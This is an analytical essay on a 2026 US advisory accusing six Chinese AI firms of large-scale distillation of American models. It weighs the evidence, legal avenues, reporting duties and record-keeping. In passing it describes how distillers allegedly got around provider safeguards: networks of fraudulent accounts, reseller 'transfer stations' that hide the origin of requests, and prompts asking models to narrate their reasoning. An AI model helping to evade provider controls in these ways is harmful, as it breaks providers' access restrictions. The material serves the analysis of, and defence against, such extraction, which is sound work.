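On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI, the maker of GLM). It alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi-K3 partly on data from Claude Fable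 5. The campaigns it describes all involve collecting a model's answers, not copying its weights.

The agencies describe how the companies got access. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signs include groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. The companies also allegedly used "transfer stations", unofficial resellers that hide where requests come from. MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds nonstop use and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately.

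These are good signs of organised bulk use, but they don't by themselves show who was behind it. The agencies' entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and abilities that each company targeted, but cite only DeepSeek's own technical report. Outsiders therefore can't check the most important step, which is linking the suspicious accounts to a named company.

Some details in the agencies' advisory conflict. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling several models between late 2024 and mid-2025. Those models include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had published the first versions of R1 and V3 by January 2025, so neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed to those versions. Later updates could have used both, but then the dates in the advisory are wrong.

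Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. Moonshot could have run that model on its own machines without an OpenAI account or a transfer station. Entries like this look like mistakes in compiling the lists. They don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on any single entry.

The dates for Kimi-K3 are possible but tight. Anthropic published its safety documentation for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported on the dispute over K3 on 23 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had about six weeks at most, which is long enough for fine-tuning but not for pretraining a large model. Responding to earlier claims by US officials, the researchers in Shen's article pointed to a lack of evidence for distillation. The advisory has since added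 detail, but little that the researchers could verify.

The companies have said almost nothing in reply. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that none of the six immediately answered Bloomberg's questions, and *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* in The Straits Times reports that Moonshot declined to comment to AFP. In AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry calls the claims groundless, describes distillation as common practice, including in the United States, and threatens countermeasures. The ministry is right about how common distillation is, but this doesn't answer the allegation that the companies used false accounts to get around restrictions.

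*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI made its own accusation of large-scale distillation against Moonshot. This may not be independent confirmation of the agencies' accusation, which could have been based on OpenAI's records.

### What account records can show

To prove distillation, an accuser has to show that someone collected a model's answers in bulk, that a particular company was responsible, and that the company trained its own model on those answers. Comparing weights helps with none of these. A distilled model's weights come from a different training run, so the comparison should find no match whether or not the accusation is true.

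Account and query records can show that someone collected a model's outputs in bulk, and sometimes who did it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, one reseller managed over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones to make the pattern harder to see. Anthropic also claimed, according to Bouchard, that data attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If that is right, it is much better evidence of who sent the requests than their number or timing.

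The records are weakest as evidence that a company trained a model on the answers. A company might buy millions of answers to test its own model or to write software, and the advisory describes MiniMax using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. The prompts can help identify the purpose, since a company has few reasons other than training to request step-by-step solutions to thousands of similar problems. The company's own training records would be better evidence.

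Marks in the answers could also help, because Sun and colleagues found that some of them pass to a model trained on those answers. The agencies recommend altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, for example by changing the style, to make them less useful for training. If a provider also recorded which alterations it sent to which account, it could later look for them in a rival's model. The alterations would have to be too distinctive to appear there by chance.

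The base-rate problem applies to accounts too. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, 20,000 of them used for distillation, and its alarm flags 90% of these and 1% of the rest. The alarm will flag 18,000 distillers and 99,800 ordinary customers, so about 85% of the flagged accounts will be innocent. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that a wrongly flagged customer gets worse answers and has no way of knowing. Asking flagged customers to prove their identity would do less harm.

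How much the answers helped is disputed. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' work. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that Anthropic attributed only 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, compared with 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest. This is a fair reason for doubt, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. The Stanford team made Alpaca with 52,000 examples, about a third of the number attributed to DeepSeek. Anthropic could also count only the exchanges it had detected.

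### How sure a platform has to be

Suppose acting on a false match does harm W, and failing to act on a true one does harm M. It makes sense to act when the probability of derivation is greater than

W / (W + M)

If acting on a false match is as harmful as ignoring a true one, the threshold for acting is a 50% chance that the match is right. If acting on a false match is 20 times as harmful, the threshold is about 95%. A match that is 67% likely to be right could therefore justify hiding a download page for two weeks but not accusing a company of a crime.

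Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website can respond to a takedown notice without judging whether one model descends from another. The notice must identify the copyrighted work and state the claimant's good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. A website that removes the files promptly avoids liability for hosting them. If the uploader formally objects, the website normally restores the files within 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant goes to court. The match matters mainly to the claimant, who can be liable for knowingly making a false claim.

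The procedure applies only to copyrighted works, and weights may not qualify. US copyright requires a human author, and a training program sets the weights automatically. A developer could reply that its staff shaped the weights by choosing the data and training settings. Sokhansanj writes that copyright could plausibly protect a model's software code, but a thief who takes only the weights may not have copied any code. No American court appears to have decided whether copyright protects weights. A website can avoid the question by relying on its own terms of use, which usually let it remove files for other reasons.

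A takedown can remove a copy published on a website, but it won't affect a service that keeps the weights on its own server.

### Licence claims

When the suspect's base is a public model, the owner may claim only that the operator broke the licence. The owner then mainly has to show that the suspect model derives from theirs, not that their model was secret or stolen. They don't need to know which descendant of the model the operator started from, because the licence can bind everyone who builds on it. This is the only legal setting where a match with a very popular base is as useful as a match with an obscure one.

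The wording of the licence determines what the match has to show. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who distributes a model built on it, or trained on its outputs, to start the model's name with "Llama". Arguing that it had only distilled the model would therefore not help an operator accused under that clause, but could be a complete defence under a licence that covers only copies and modified versions of the weights.

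In a civil case in an American court, the claimant normally has to show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. In principle, a 67% probability of derivation would be enough, but a judge first has to allow testimony from the expert who calculated it. Federal judges consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether it has a known error rate and whether specialists accept it. A test with a calculated false-positive rate would have a much better chance of being accepted than one whose developers chose the cut-off after seeing their results. No court seems to have ruled on whether a statistical fingerprint of a language model meets this standard.

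### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law is the most natural fit for a stolen private model. In the United States, the owner must show that the weights were valuable because they were secret and that it took reasonable measures to protect them. It must also show that the defendant acquired the weights by improper means, or used them when it knew or should have known that someone else had acquired them that way. The law explicitly allows a competitor to reach the same result by independent work or reverse engineering.

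A match with weights that the owner kept only on its own servers is strong evidence of use and rules out independent work. It also makes it likely that somebody acquired the weights improperly, though not necessarily the defendant, who may have bought the model from a supplier in good faith. But a defendant who keeps using the model after receiving a letter that explains the match can hardly claim ignorance. The owner will struggle to show that the weights are still secret once they have been on a public torrent for months, as LLaMA's were.

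A court will usually not make a defendant hand over its weights until the model's owner has described a plausible case, so the owner may first have to build one from black-box tests and its own logs. In 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI before it reached that stage. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI's complaint didn't plausibly allege that OpenAI had knowingly received or exploited secrets brought by former xAI employees. The suit was about employees, not a matching model, but an owner with a match would face the same questions about what the defendant knew.

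The closest ruling to a judgment on copied weights is the Beijing Intellectual Property Court's appeal decision of 31 March 2025, about a model that Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, used to turn photographs into comic-style pictures. The court found that a rival had unlawfully built the model's architecture and parameters into its own camera app, according to MLex's *ByteDance's Douyin wins appeal to safeguard its AI model via competition law* (2025). China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) reports that the court held that a model's structure and parameters "constitute competitive interests" under the law against unfair competition, and calls this a first for China. The court refused copyright protection, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). The judgment suggests that an owner can win without relying on secrecy or copyright by showing that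 a competitor took its parameters, but courts in other countries don't have to follow it.

Distillation is a poor fit for trade-secret law. Sokhansanj argues that a model's ordinary answers aren't secret, because anyone with an account can get them, and that a claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained hidden material such as the model's full private reasoning. In July 2026, Sokhansanj saw no evidence that they had. Two months later, the advisory alleged something close to this, that distillers had prompted models to narrate the reasoning behind answers they had already given. But a model that complies may be composing a new explanation instead of revealing its original reasoning, and the owner would have to compare the two to find out.

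The stronger claim may be about how the distillers got access. Breaking a provider's terms of use isn't normally a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, especially since the Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Sokhansanj thinks using false identities to return after a ban could be a crime. To support that claim, the owner needs records of the bans and of who came back. How the answers were later used matters less.

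### Government accusations

A government can accuse a company without meeting any court's standard of proof, and may rely on intelligence that it won't publish. Readers then have to judge the accusation by how specific it is, whether anyone independent has confirmed it and how carefully it separates what is known from what is inferred. The September advisory is specific but has little or no independent confirmation. As for separating knowledge from inference, the agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than state direction. SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns.

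Governments can also act on a doubtful result in ways that courts cannot. An agency choosing a supplier could reasonably avoid a model that has a 30% chance of being stolen. Mistaken sanctions would do far more damage than a mistaken purchasing decision. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill before Congress, would provide for sanctions in distillation cases. If officials used it against a company because of a match between models, they would need the same evidence of acquisition and operation as a court, because a match with a public or leaked model doesn't establish either.

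### Duties to report stolen weights

A match may be the first sign that somebody has stolen a model, and the developer may then have to report the theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Amendments brought its text close to California's, apparently including the requirement of death or injury. The theft of a model that is then used only to summarise contracts would trigger neither law.

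Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving their most capable models, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of becoming aware of them. How strong a match must be before a developer is "aware" of a theft is a matter of judgement, but a developer that finds a match should at least check its logs immediately.

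### The records an owner should keep

Owners have to create most of the useful evidence before a dispute begins, and keeping it costs little compared with training. The simplest method is to deposit a cryptographic hash of every version of the weights with an outside body that confirms the date. The deposit proves that the owner had that exact file on that date. The hash can also be used to identify, within minutes, an unmodified base model stored beside an adapter on a seized server, but it can't be used to recognise a fine-tuned or quantised descendant.

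The owner should also keep a random sample of the training text, with each passage's position in the training order. A million passages of 64 tokens take up about a quarter of a gigabyte. Early checkpoints need much more space, but the owner can use them to answer an accusation that it copied someone else's model, as Upstage did with its training logs. The owner should register any planted marks before release, together with the number of matches that will count as proof. If the marks are short enough to guess, the owner should add a long random string to them before hashing. Otherwise, anyone with the hash could try likely marks until one produced it.

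None of this shows how a copy got out. To show that, the owner needs a record of who received the weights, which version they received and on what terms, and logs of each access to the files. RAND's researchers found that the most capable intruders often go unnoticed for years, so a company that deletes its logs after 90 days will usually not have them when it needs them. A company that sells access to its model should also keep account, payment and network records. Prompts may contain customers' private data, and privacy law may require the company to delete them sooner.

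The owner should write down its test procedure, including the control models and the cut-off, before running the test, and keep the results for every suspect model it tests. A court that sees only the match can't tell how many other models the owner tested.
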